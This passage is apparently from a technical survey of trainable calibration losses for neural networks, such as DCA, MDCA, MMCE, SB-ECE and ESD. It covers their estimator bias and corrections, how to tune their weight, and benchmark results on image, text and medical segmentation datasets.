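Liang and colleagues tested DCA on four medical image datasets with four networks each. DCA lowered average ECE from 0.101 to 0.035, compared with 0.043 for temperature scaling, without reducing average accuracy. It had the lower ECE in 13 of the 16 cases. The other three were all on a mammography dataset, where a ResNet had an ECE of 0.031 with temperature scaling and 0.080 with DCA. On tissue images in eight classes, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin rose from an average of 0.27 without calibration to 0.54 with DCA,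 and temperature scaling did about as badly. The worst bin may hold few images, but the result is consistent with a term that controls only the overall average.

Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, extended the idea to every class. Their multi-class version, MDCA, compares the average probability given to class $k$ with the share of the batch that belongs to it:

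$$\mathrm{MDCA}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_{ik}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_{ik}\right| ,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability and $t_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class of example $i$ and 0 otherwise. The class shares come from the labels and don't depend on the network, so the whole gradient comes from the probabilities. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues count this as an advantage over DCA, whose accuracy part is not differentiable. In practice the two gradients work alike, because accuracy has zero slope except at the jumps.

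MDCA also constrains the classes that the model ranks below first, which DCA ignores. Paired with focal loss, it reached an ECE of 0.72 percent on CIFAR-100, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 1.90 percent. But errors in opposite directions still cancel within a class, and a model that predicted the overall class frequencies for every input would have an MDCA of zero apart from sampling noise. With 100 classes and a batch of 128, each class appears only 1.28 times per batch on average, so the observed class shares are very coarse.

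### Comparing predictions of similar confidence

Sorting predictions by confidence prevents most of this cancellation. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, replaced the hard bins of ECE with overlapping ones. If $\xi_m$ is the centre of bin $m$, a prediction with confidence $z$ belongs to that bin to the degree

$$u_m(z)=\frac{e^{-(z-\xi_m)^2/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}e^{-(z-\xi_l)^2/\tau}} .$$

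The soft-binned ECE uses these degrees as weights. Each bin has a size $S_m=\sum_i u_m(z_i)$, a weighted accuracy $A_m$ and a weighted mean confidence $C_m$, and the term is

$$\text{SB-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{S_m}{n}\,|A_m-C_m| .$$

A second version squares the gaps and takes the root of the sum. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the bins overlap. With 15 bins and $\tau=0.01$, a confidence of 0.82 belongs 37 percent to the nearest bin, 28 percent to the next and 20 percent to a third. With $\tau=0.0001$, it belongs almost entirely to the nearest bin.

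Ordinary hard-binned ECE has a gradient because the mean confidence of a bin changes with every prediction in it, so it acts like a separate DCA for each bin. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) trained with it directly in *ESD* and found that it improved calibration in large batches. Karandikar and colleagues had argued that it cannot serve as a training loss, based on the fact that bin membership has zero slope inside a bin and no defined slope at its edges. Soft bins add the slope that comes from moving a prediction between bins.

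*Meta-Calibration* (2021) uses a variant of soft binning that also makes the accuracy part differentiable, by replacing the right-or-wrong score with a smooth approximation. Lane reports that this variant tracks ECE more closely than SB-ECE and gives better calibrated models. For recalibration after training, Karandikar and colleagues fitted the temperature in temperature scaling by minimising SB-ECE instead of cross-entropy, and *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) builds its loss on the same measure.

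The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) does without bins. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018) introduced it in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*. It compares every pair of predictions in the batch and gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_i-z_i)(c_j-z_j)\,k(z_i,z_j),\qquad k(z,z')=e^{-|z-z'|/0.4}.$$

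The function $k$ is a kernel, a measure of similarity, here the Laplacian kernel with width 0.4. Two neighbouring predictions that are both overconfident contribute a positive product, and so do two that are both underconfident. In the example with confidences of 1.0 and 0.6, the kernel between the two halves is $e^{-1}=0.37$, and the error over the whole population is

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2-2\times0.1^2\times0.37}=0.11 .$$

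MMCE detects the error that DCA misses. Kumar and colleagues proved that its population value is zero only for a calibrated model, provided the kernel is "universal", meaning flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives a further reason to choose the Laplacian kernel. With that kernel, but not with the Gaussian, MMCE reliably indicates how far a model is from the nearest calibrated one.

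As in DCA, the gradient during training passes through the confidences but not through the choice of class. DCA is a limiting case of both measures. MMCE reduces to DCA when the kernel is so wide that $k=1$ for every pair, and SB-ECE does so when $\tau$ is so large that every prediction belongs equally to all bins. A kernel width of 0.4 is already broad for a network whose confidences mostly lie between 0.8 and 1.0, since $k$ never falls below 0.61 in that range.

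Kumar and colleagues got better results from a weighted form that gives the correct and the wrong predictions equal total weight, because wrong predictions are rarer in the training data than in new data. With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong predictions, it is

$$\mathrm{MMCE}_w^2=\sum_{c_i=c_j=0}\frac{z_iz_j\,k_{ij}}{n_0^2}+\sum_{c_i=c_j=1}\frac{(1-z_i)(1-z_j)\,k_{ij}}{n_1^2}-2\sum_{c_i=1,\;c_j=0}\frac{(1-z_i)z_j\,k_{ij}}{n_0n_1},$$

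where $k_{ij}=k(z_i,z_j)$. This form no longer measures calibration on the original data. If every prediction has confidence $z$, it equals $|1-2z|$ whatever the accuracy, so a calibrated model with confidence 0.8 scores 0.6 and the minimum is at 0.5. The weighted form can therefore cause underconfidence if $\lambda$ is too large. Researchers still use it, as *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) does with a smooth approximation that lets gradients reach the scores.

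On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that MMCE preserved more of the high-confidence predictions than other methods. It made 72 percent of its predictions at 99.7 percent confidence, while temperature scaling made 40 percent at 99.6 percent and the confidence penalty made 7 percent at 96.9 percent.

### Soft AvUC

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration loss (AvUC) sorts predictions into four groups by whether they are accurate or inaccurate and whether their entropy is below a threshold $\kappa$ ("certain") or above it ("uncertain"). The goal of training is to shrink the two undesirable groups, accurate but uncertain (AU) and inaccurate but certain (IC).

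The original version, by Krishnan and Tickoo, weighted each inaccurate but certain prediction by $(1-z_i)(1-\tanh h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its entropy. Raising confidence makes the factor $1-z_i$ smaller, so training could reduce the loss by making a wrong prediction more confident. Correct but uncertain predictions had the reverse problem. When Karandikar and colleagues used AvUC on ordinary networks the results were poorly calibrated, and blocking the gradient through $z_i$ fixed the problem. Their soft version removes $z_i$ from the weights and replaces the hard threshold with

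$$s(h^*)=\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\frac1\tau\ln\frac{h^*(1-\kappa)}{(1-h^*)\kappa}\right),$$

where $h^*=h/\ln K$ is the entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The function $s$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $h^*=\kappa$. The loss is then

$$\text{S-AvUC}=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n_{AU}+n_{IC}}{n_{AC}+n_{IU}}\right).$$

Here $n_{AU}$ is the sum of $s(h_i^*)\tanh h_i$ over the correct predictions, and $n_{IU}$ is the same sum over the wrong ones. Likewise, $n_{AC}$ and $n_{IC}$ are the sums of $(1-s(h_i^*))(1-\tanh h_i)$ over the correct and wrong predictions, respectively. Gradients flow through the entropies, and correctness stays fixed.

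Soft AvUC rewards separating correct predictions from wrong ones but does not estimate calibration error. If every prediction in a batch has the same entropy and 80 percent are right, the loss is lowest at zero entropy, or full confidence. It still calibrated networks well in practice, and reduced ECE more than MMCE or SB-ECE did across the datasets and base losses that Karandikar and colleagues tested. Their best soft objective cut ECE on CIFAR-100 by 82 percent, with a 0.7 percent relative loss of accuracy.

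### How a small batch inflates the error

If a perfectly calibrated model makes every prediction with confidence 0.8, each $c_i$ has variance $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, so the accuracy of a batch of 128 has variance $0.16/128=0.00125$. Since the true gap is zero, this variance is also the expected squared gap. The standard deviation is 0.035, and the mean absolute deviation of a roughly normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. DCA therefore averages about 0.028 even though the model is perfectly calibrated, so the term penalises sampling noise.

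For a group with confidence $z$ and true accuracy $a$, the general result is

$$E\bigl[(\text{observed gap})^2\bigr]=(a-z)^2+\frac{a(1-a)}{n} .$$

The second part, the estimator bias, outweighs the real error when the true gap is below about 0.035 with a batch of 128, or below about 0.018 with a batch of 512. A badly overconfident network has a gap several times as large, so the bias matters mainly late in training or for a network that was nearly calibrated at the start. At perfect calibration, DCA pushes confidence up in about half the batches and down in the other half. These pushes roughly cancel over time, but the individual pushes don't get weaker as the model improves.

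Binning makes the noise worse. Splitting the same 128 predictions into four equal groups of 32 doubles the expected absolute gap to about 0.056. Yoon and colleagues found that batch size mattered when they used hard-binned ECE as a calibration term on CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy alone gave a test ECE of 22.4 percent. Adding the term lowered it to 14.6 percent with batches of 512, 18.1 percent with 256 and 21.0 percent with 128. They suggest estimator bias as the reason, though smaller batches also make the gradient noisier.

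### Dropping the diagonal pairs

In MMCE the bias has a single source, the pairs in which a prediction meets itself. These are the diagonal of the $n\times n$ table of pairs. Since $k(z,z)=1$, they add up to

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n(c_i-z_i)^2=\frac{\mathrm{BS}}{n},$$

which is the Brier score for confidence divided by the batch size. It is never negative, and for the calibrated model at 0.8 it averages $0.16/128$, the same 0.00125 as before. Two different predictions have independent errors, so their product averages to the true squared kernel error, which is zero for a calibrated model. The correction leaves out the diagonal and divides by the number of pairs that remain:

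$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}(c_i-z_i)(c_j-z_j)\,k(z_i,z_j).$$

*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) proves that this estimate is unbiased for a general kernel error that covers whole probability vectors and includes MMCE as a special case. It also gives a faster version that averages over non-overlapping pairs, matching the first prediction with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. This version is also unbiased and takes time proportional to $n$ instead of $n^2$, but it is much noisier because a batch of 128 gives only 64 pairs instead of 8,128.

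When the true calibration error is zero, an unbiased estimate of it must sometimes be negative. If 102 of the 128 predictions at 0.8 are correct, the full sum is 0.00001 and the corrected one is −0.0013. For this calibrated model, the corrected estimate is negative in about two batches out of three. Kumar and colleagues use the square root of MMCE² in their loss, but a negative estimate has no real square root. A developer who uses the correction should therefore train on MMCE² directly. Taking the root would also bring back some bias, because the square root of an unbiased estimate is not unbiased.

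The diagonal harms training less than its size suggests, because the Brier score is proper and its gradient on fresh data pulls confidence towards the true probability of being correct. The bias matters more when someone uses the term's value to measure calibration or compares values from batches of different sizes.

### Subtracting the variance in ESD

The Expected Squared Difference (ESD) of Yoon and colleagues needs neither bins nor a kernel width. It starts from the running totals behind the KS calibration error. For each prediction $i$, take all the other predictions with confidence no higher than $z_i$ and compute their accumulated gap:

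$$g_{ij}=\mathbf 1[z_j\le z_i]\,(c_j-z_j),\qquad \bar g_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}g_{ij}.$$

The KS error takes the largest such gap, while ESD averages their squares. Simply averaging $\bar g_i^2$ would overstate the error. If the true mean of $g_{ij}$ is $\mu_i$ and its variance is $\sigma_i^2$, then

$$E[\bar g_i^2]=\mu_i^2+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n-1}.$$

ESD replaces the unknown $\sigma_i^2$ with the sample variance and subtracts it:

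$$\mathrm{ESD}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\bar g_i^2-\frac{s_i^2}{n-1}\right],\qquad s_i^2=\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{j\ne i}(g_{ij}-\bar g_i)^2 .$$

In the example with all confidences at 0.8, the subtraction removes $0.16/127=0.00126$ on average, so the expected value is zero. The bracket expands to the average of $g_{ij}g_{il}$ over all pairs with $j\ne l$, so subtracting the variance is the same correction as dropping the diagonal pairs from a kernel sum.

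Yoon and colleagues proved that ESD is unbiased and consistent, and that the quantity it estimates is zero only for a calibrated model. They also argued that its gradient is unbiased, but to do so they swap the order of differentiation and averaging, which can fail for functions with jumps, such as the indicator $\mathbf 1[z_j\le z_i]$. Training holds the ranking of the predictions fixed, so the gradient flows only through $c_j-z_j$.

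ESD is more sensitive to errors at low confidence than at high confidence, because a gap at low confidence stays in the running total at every higher threshold. Suppose a tenth of the predictions share one confidence and are off by 0.2, while the rest are calibrated. If that tenth has the lowest confidence, the gap of 0.02 appears at every threshold and the true ESD is 0.0004. If it has the highest confidence, the gap appears only at the highest threshold and the true ESD is 0.00004. An isolated error therefore counts least at high confidence, where most of an overconfident network's predictions fall.

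In their main comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained networks on six datasets with batches of 512. The table shows ECE in percent for two of the datasets, averaged over five runs. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Loss | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, after temperature scaling | ImageNet100 | ImageNet100, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.8 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
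| with MMCE | 13.9 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| with SB-ECE | 14.7 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| with ESD | 13.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

All three terms lowered accuracy by about one point. After temperature scaling, they still had lower ECE than cross-entropy, but by less than a point, and the differences between them were within the variation across runs. The comparison doesn't show how much the bias correction contributed, because ESD also differs from the other terms in other ways. ESD still improved calibration with smaller batches. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 3.1 percent with batches of 512 and 3.9 percent with batches of 64, against 5.5 percent for cross-entropy.

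Training takes about the same time with any of the three terms, but ESD saves computation in tuning. MMCE needs a kernel width, SB-ECE needs a number of bins and a $\tau$, and both methods proved sensitive to these settings.

### The kernel-density estimate

MMCE and ESD are zero at perfect calibration, but away from it neither converges to the usual calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. MMCE can therefore be correctly described as consistent or inconsistent, depending on what it is meant to estimate. Kumar and colleagues call it consistent because it converges to its own population value, at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, list it as inconsistent because it does not converge to the usual calibration error.

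Popordanoska and colleagues estimate the usual error directly, for the whole probability vector. For each prediction, they take a weighted average of the true labels of the other examples, giving more weight to those with similar predictions, and measure its distance from the prediction:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\left\|\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(p_j;p_i)\,t_i}{\sum_{i\ne j}k(p_j;p_i)}-p_j\right\|_r^r .$$

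Here $p_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $t_i$ is the label as a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, and $r$ is 1 for the absolute error or 2 for the squared error. The weights come from kernel density estimation, which builds a smooth density from a small bump around each data point. The bumps are Dirichlet densities (Beta densities for two classes), which suit predicted probabilities because they are defined only for non-negative values that sum to one. The expression is differentiable in the predictions.

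The estimate converges to the true error as the sample grows and the bandwidth, the width of the kernel, shrinks. In simulations with four and eight classes, it approached the known true error, while binned estimates were still poor with 20,000 points.

The corrected version for squared error starts from an identity. For two classes, let $f$ be the predicted probability of class 1, $y$ the label (0 or 1) and $m=E[y\mid f]$ the true frequency of class 1 at that prediction. The refinement part of the Brier score is then $E[m(1-m)]$, and $E[m]$ is just the overall share of class 1, which training can't change. Minimising the Brier score plus $\lambda$ times the squared calibration error is therefore the same as minimising

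$$E[(f-y)^2]+\gamma\,E[m^2],\qquad \gamma=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Only $E[m^2]$ is hard to estimate. Squaring the weighted average of labels would again include each example paired with itself, so the corrected estimate removes those products from both parts of the ratio. With $k_{ji}=k(f_j;f_i)$, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{\bigl(\sum_{i\ne j}k_{ji}y_i\bigr)^2-\sum_{i\ne j}(k_{ji}y_i)^2}{\bigl(\sum_{i\ne j}k_{ji}\bigr)^2-\sum_{i\ne j}k_{ji}^2}.$$

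The paper's main text mistakenly includes an extra $y_i$ in the last sum. If 128 examples all have $f=0.8$ and the model is calibrated, the uncorrected estimate averages 0.6413 and the corrected one averages 0.64, the true value.

When the kernel weights vary, some bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Popordanoska and colleagues show that this bias shrinks as $1/n$. They expand the ratio as a geometric series, estimate the leading error terms and subtract them, which leaves a bias of order $1/n^2$. These rates describe the ratio's bias for a fixed kernel. The kernel also blends predictions that differ in accuracy, and only a smaller bandwidth reduces the resulting error.

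The training experiments used the absolute error without this correction. On a set of skin-lesion images, the term lowered a DenseNet's calibration error for the full probability vector from 0.57 to 0.37 and raised accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, it raised the calibration error of one of four networks from 0.13 to 0.18. The experiments used the same estimator as the training term and the test measure, which may favour it over its competitors. The computation grows as $n^2$ in the batch size, but a training epoch on CIFAR-10 took at most 4 percent longer. Kumar and colleagues reported an overhead of at most 10 percent for MMCE.

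Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, applied the estimate to object detectors, where a prediction can be partly correct if its box overlaps the true one. They object that some earlier calibration losses for detectors penalise $|z_i-c_i|$ for each prediction separately. The average of that quantity is at least as large as the calibration error and doesn't converge to it. This per-prediction penalty is also the improper absolute-difference score from the first section.

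### Which errors allow an exact correction

All the exact corrections above apply to squared quantities. To see why, suppose every prediction in a sample has the same confidence $z$ and is correct with probability $a$. The expected value of any statistic computed from $n$ such outcomes is a polynomial in $a$. The squared gap $(a-z)^2$ is a polynomial, and the outcomes of two predictions are enough to estimate it without bias. The absolute gap $|a-z|$ has a corner at $a=z$, so it is not a polynomial, and no estimator of it is unbiased for every $a$.

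This limits the claim by Popordanoska and colleagues that their scheme also achieves a bias of order $1/n^2$ for the absolute error. The scheme corrects the ratio inside the absolute value. In the example with all confidences at 0.8, the ratio has no bias, yet the expected absolute gap is still 0.028. The claim is reasonable when the real gap is well above the noise. If accuracy were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the bias of the absolute gap would be below 0.001.

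The calibration error associated with cross-entropy uses KL divergence, and in 2022 it had no estimator with known statistical properties. Popordanoska and colleagues supplied one in 2023, along with a general recipe for estimating any calibration error that comes from a proper scoring rule. They estimate the refinement error with the same kernel-weighted averages and subtract it from the total loss. The resulting estimator is consistent, but as of December 2023 no known correction reduced its $1/n$ bias to order $1/n^2$ for the KL error. KL divergence contains logarithms and is not a polynomial in $a$ either, so later work can reduce the bias but cannot remove it for every model. Newer kernel terms, such as those in *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023), extend trainable calibration to regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class.

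The table compares the terms for a batch of $n$ examples, $K$ classes and $M$ bins. The "Consistent for" column gives the quantity that each estimate approaches as the sample grows. The last column excludes the network's own computation.

| Term | Consistent for | Estimator bias | Cost grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCA | Gap between overall confidence and accuracy | Upward | $n$ |
| MDCA | Average gap between class probability and class share | Upward | $nK$ |
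| SB-ECE | Its own soft-binned error | Upward near calibration | $nM$ |
| Soft AvUC | No calibration error | Not applicable | $nK$ |
| MMCE, all pairs | Its own kernel error | Upward, order $1/n$ for the square | $n^2$ |
| Squared kernel error, no diagonal | The same kernel error, squared | None | $n^2$ |
| Squared kernel error, separate pairs | The same kernel error, squared | None | $n$ |
| ESD | Mean squared running gap | None | $n^2$ |
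| Kernel density, squared error | Squared calibration error | Order $1/n$, or $1/n^2$ with the series correction | $n^2$ |
| Kernel density, KL error | KL calibration error | Order $1/n$ | $n^2$ |

### Batches the network has already fitted

Every proof of unbiasedness assumes that the examples are independent of the model. Training breaks this assumption, because the network has already adjusted its weights to the labels in the batch. Its accuracy is therefore higher on these examples than on new ones, so the measured gap understates overconfidence. None of the corrections above removes that error. If the network gets every training example right, accuracy is 1, and DCA, MMCE and ESD all push confidence towards 1, as cross-entropy does. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE cannot prevent overfitting at that point.

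Karandikar and colleagues responded with interleaved training, which splits the training set in two and uses one part for the classification loss and the other for the calibration term. Yoon and colleagues used the same scheme for all three terms in their comparison, setting aside 10 percent of the training data for calibration. The network is never trained on the labels of that part with cross-entropy, so its accuracy there is closer to its accuracy on new data. This leaves fewer examples for learning the classes, which may explain part of the lost point of accuracy. Training also reuses the set-aside examples in every epoch, so over a long run the network can start to fit its confidence to them as well.

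## Setting the weight of the term and checking the trained model

The calibration term's effect depends on whether the developer reserves training data for it, which classification loss they pair it with, its weight $\lambda$, the batch size and when in training it starts. These choices decide whether the term helps.

### Base loss

The classification loss can matter more than the calibration term. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues added MDCA, a calibration term that compares each class's average predicted probability with its share of the examples, to three classification losses. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, MDCA lowered ECE from 9.3 to 9.0 percent with cross-entropy, from 8.9 to 1.5 with label smoothing and from 2.3 to 0.7 with focal loss. Replacing cross-entropy with focal loss, without MDCA, lowered ECE from 9.3 to 2.3 percent.

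On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of news posts in 20 topics, MDCA raised ECE with every base loss. In the worst case, label smoothing, ECE rose from 3.5 to 17.3 percent. The class-wise calibration error fell in the same runs. MDCA acts on the probabilities of all the classes, so it can improve their calibration on average while the calibration of the top prediction, which is all that ECE measures, gets worse.

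### Weight

A weight that suits one term is a poor guide for another, because the terms have different scales. In MDCA, the average probabilities and the class shares each sum to one, so their $K$ absolute differences add up to at most 2. The term is the mean of these differences, so it is at most $2/K$, or 0.02 with 100 classes, whereas DCA can approach 1. ESD squares its gaps, so an error of 0.1 in every prediction gives a value of at most 0.01. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 25 for MDCA and found that the term had little effect at weights below 1. Yoon and colleagues searched 14 weights from 0.2 to 10 for each of their three terms.

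Too large a weight costs accuracy, because a calibration term doesn't reward telling the classes apart.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, set the weight from the losses themselves, for a term aimed at shifted data:

$$\lambda=\left(\frac{\sum_i L_{\text{class},i}}{\sum_i C_i}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $i$ counts training steps. At $\gamma=1$ the weighted term is about as large as the cross-entropy. On handwritten digits, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered a small ResNet's ECE from 8.8 to 7.9 percent, but the gain in accuracy over plain cross-entropy shrank from 1.7 to 0.9 points. At 1.5, ECE was back up to 8.4 percent and the gain was down to 0.5 points, so the extra weight had made both worse.

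The rule for choosing a model matters as much as the range of weights searched. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues kept the model with the highest validation accuracy, which protects accuracy but can favour a weight too small to calibrate the network. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, plotted error rate against ECE and looked for the models closest to zero on both. They avoided the Brier score because differences in accuracy tend to dominate it. A simple alternative is to set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in advance and choose the best-calibrated model within that limit.

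### Batch size

Larger batches give a less noisy estimate of calibration error but don't always improve calibration. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues varied the batch size for a 32-layer ResNet trained with MDCA on CIFAR-10. Calibration was best at 64 or 128 and slightly worse on either side. They attribute the decline at large sizes to the optimiser, since networks trained with very large batches tend to generalise less well, and focal loss alone showed the same decline. Changing the batch size also changes how much of the term is sampling noise, so the developer needs to search for $\lambda$ again.

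Dong and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by keeping running averages of each bin's statistics across batches. With batches of 100, a LeNet (a small early image network) had an ECE of 8.5 percent with running averages and 8.9 percent when the term was computed from each batch alone. A DenseNet had an ECE of 9.2 percent with running averages and 9.1 percent without them. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

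### When the term vanishes

Late in training, a network may have an accuracy of 0.999 and a mean confidence of 0.998 on its training examples, which makes DCA 0.001. On new images, the same network might have an accuracy of 0.75 and a mean confidence of 0.93. The term doesn't include this gap of 0.18 because it is computed only on training examples. At this point, a squared term such as ESD has almost no gradient, and DCA pushes confidence even higher because mean confidence is still below accuracy on the training examples.

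A low value of the calibration term on the training set is no evidence that the term worked, because ECE can approach zero on the training set while it rises on the test set. Yoon and colleagues found this with plain cross-entropy. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that the test ECE of networks large enough to fit their training data ends close to their test error. This is expected if confidence is near 1 everywhere, because the gap between confidence and accuracy then equals the error rate. Throughout training, the gap between training and test ECE also stayed below the gap between training and test error, so better generalisation limits miscalibration too. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), all the methods compared reached near-zero training ECE, and the differences between them appeared only on test data.

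The calibration term should be active before the network has fitted its training set, and should preferably be computed on held-out data. Yoon and colleagues used held-out data with the unweighted form of MMCE because the weighted form already corrects for overfitting.

Changing the loss abruptly partway through training can also make training unstable. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tested two methods that do this, self-adaptive training (SAT) and a contrastive method called CCL-SC. In both, the loss spiked at the switch and ECE fluctuated, and some runs never recovered. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CCL-SC's accuracy was 19.6 percent in all five runs, as would happen if the model gave every image the same label. Yet its ECE was 0.6 percent, the lowest in the comparison.

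Such collapses may also have causes other than the switch. Focal loss keeps the same form throughout training, yet its mean accuracy on SVHN was 66 percent with a standard deviation of 42. Two collapsed runs out of five would produce those figures, so developers should look at each run separately.

### Held-out data

Training with a calibration term can need four separate sets of data. For CIFAR-100, Yoon and colleagues set aside 10,000 test images and 5,000 validation images, then used a tenth of the remaining 45,000 for the calibration term. The validation images are for choosing $\lambda$ and fitting a temperature. They can't also provide the final score, because the lowest of 14 noisy ECE values is usually lower than the model's true calibration error.

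Sampling noise gives even a perfectly calibrated model a nonzero measured ECE. With 5,000 predictions spread evenly over 15 bins and accuracy near 0.75, that ECE averages about 0.019. Real predictions are concentrated in the highest-confidence bins, where there is less noise, but a difference in ECE of a few tenths of a percentage point between two weights still means little.

### Comparisons on clean data

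The table shows the 2022 results of Hebbalaguppe and colleagues. Each cell gives ECE in percent, followed by accuracy where they report it. The models were a 56-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a 34-layer ResNet for Tiny-ImageNet, and a small convolutional network for 20 Newsgroups.

| Training loss | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.3 | 1.8 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
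| Cross-entropy with MDCA | 9.0 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| Cross-entropy with DCA | 9.3 / 56.6 | 0.5 / 96.7 | 17.4 / 63.3 | 15.3 / 71.9 |
| Cross-entropy with MMCE | 8.6 / 71.3 | 4.5 / 95.7 | 9.7 / 59.3 | 12.7 / 71.4 |
| Label smoothing | 8.9 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Focal loss | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 13.4 |
| Focal loss with MDCA | 0.7 / 70.2 | 0.2 / 96.2 | 2.0 / 62.5 | 16.6 / 72.1 |

Focal loss with MDCA had the lowest ECE on all three image datasets, but the comparison favours it because DCA and MMCE were combined with cross-entropy instead. When MDCA was also combined with cross-entropy, it did no better than MMCE on CIFAR-100 and much worse on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison also used the weighted form of MMCE, with a weight of 2 or 4 and no set-aside data. That form favours a confidence of 0.5, which may explain why it made calibration worse on SVHN. DCA's accuracy of 56.6 percent on CIFAR-100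 looks like a failed run or a misprint, since a shallower network with the same loss reached 70.3 percent.

Socrates Loss, which Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues published in April 2026, adds an extra "unknown" class to the classifier. With $p_y$ the probability of the true class and $p_u$ that of the unknown class, the loss for one example is

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\bigl[t\ln p_y+b(1-t)\ln p_u\bigr],\qquad b=\max_{k\ne y}p_k-p_u .$$

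The factor in front comes from focal loss. The target $t$ starts at 1 and moves slightly towards the current prediction after each epoch, when it becomes $\alpha t+(1-\alpha)p_y$. The penalty $b$ is positive when some wrong class has a higher probability than the unknown class. Suppose $p_y$ stays at 0.5, a rival class has 0.3 and the unknown class has 0.1, so that $b=0.2$. With $\alpha=0.99$, $t$ falls to 0.68 after 100 epochs, and the weight on the unknown class grows from zero to 0.06. For examples that remain hard to classify, training thus shifts probability to "unknown" instead of to a wrong answer.

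Each cell below gives ECE in percent, then accuracy, averaged over five runs. VGG-16 is an older image network, and ViT is a Vision Transformer trained from scratch.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, temperature scaled | Socrates Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.1 / 88.5 | 4.7 / 88.5 | 4.4 / 88.4 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 1.6 / 97.2 | 1.6 / 97.2 | 2.5 / 97.3 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 7.3 / 78.3 | 2.3 / 78.4 | 0.8 / 77.7 |
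| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13.2 / 72.1 | 3.0 / 72.1 | 3.5 / 71.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 10.2 / 77.8 | 2.9 / 77.6 | 2.9 / 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 16.4 / 49.0 | 1.8 / 48.4 | 4.1 / 49.1 |

Socrates Loss improved calibration over plain cross-entropy in five of the six cases and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, it was also better calibrated than focal loss, which had an ECE of 7.5 percent. When Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer instead, Socrates Loss left it underconfident, with an ECE of 5.3 percent at 91.8 percent accuracy. CCL-SC, which had collapsed on SVHN, reached an ECE of 0.6 percent at 92.5 percent accuracy.

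### Medical segmentation

Segmentation assigns a class to every voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, so a single scan supplies enough predictions for a calibration term to work without large batches, although neighbouring voxels are not independent. Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, trained with two image patches per batch.

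Their term is the average calibration error (ACE), which weights every bin equally, however few voxels it holds. Suppose 99 percent of voxels are background and fall in the lowest of ten bins, which has a gap of 0.001, and the rest are spread over the other nine, each with a gap of 0.2. ECE is then 0.003 and ACE is 0.18. The voxels that barely affect ECE often lie along the edge of an organ or tumour, where a doctor most needs to know how certain the model is.

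The table gives ACE and then the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and the true region $B$ as $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$. The baseline loss combines cross-entropy with a Dice loss.

| Scans | Baseline | Temperature scaled | With ACE, hard bins | With ACE, soft bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.136 / 0.871 | 0.102 / 0.871 | 0.101 / 0.870 | 0.073 / 0.864 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.107 / 0.883 | 0.093 / 0.883 | 0.103 / 0.881 | 0.087 / 0.879 |
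| Brain tumours | 0.146 / 0.905 | 0.135 / 0.905 | 0.132 / 0.905 | 0.102 / 0.888 |
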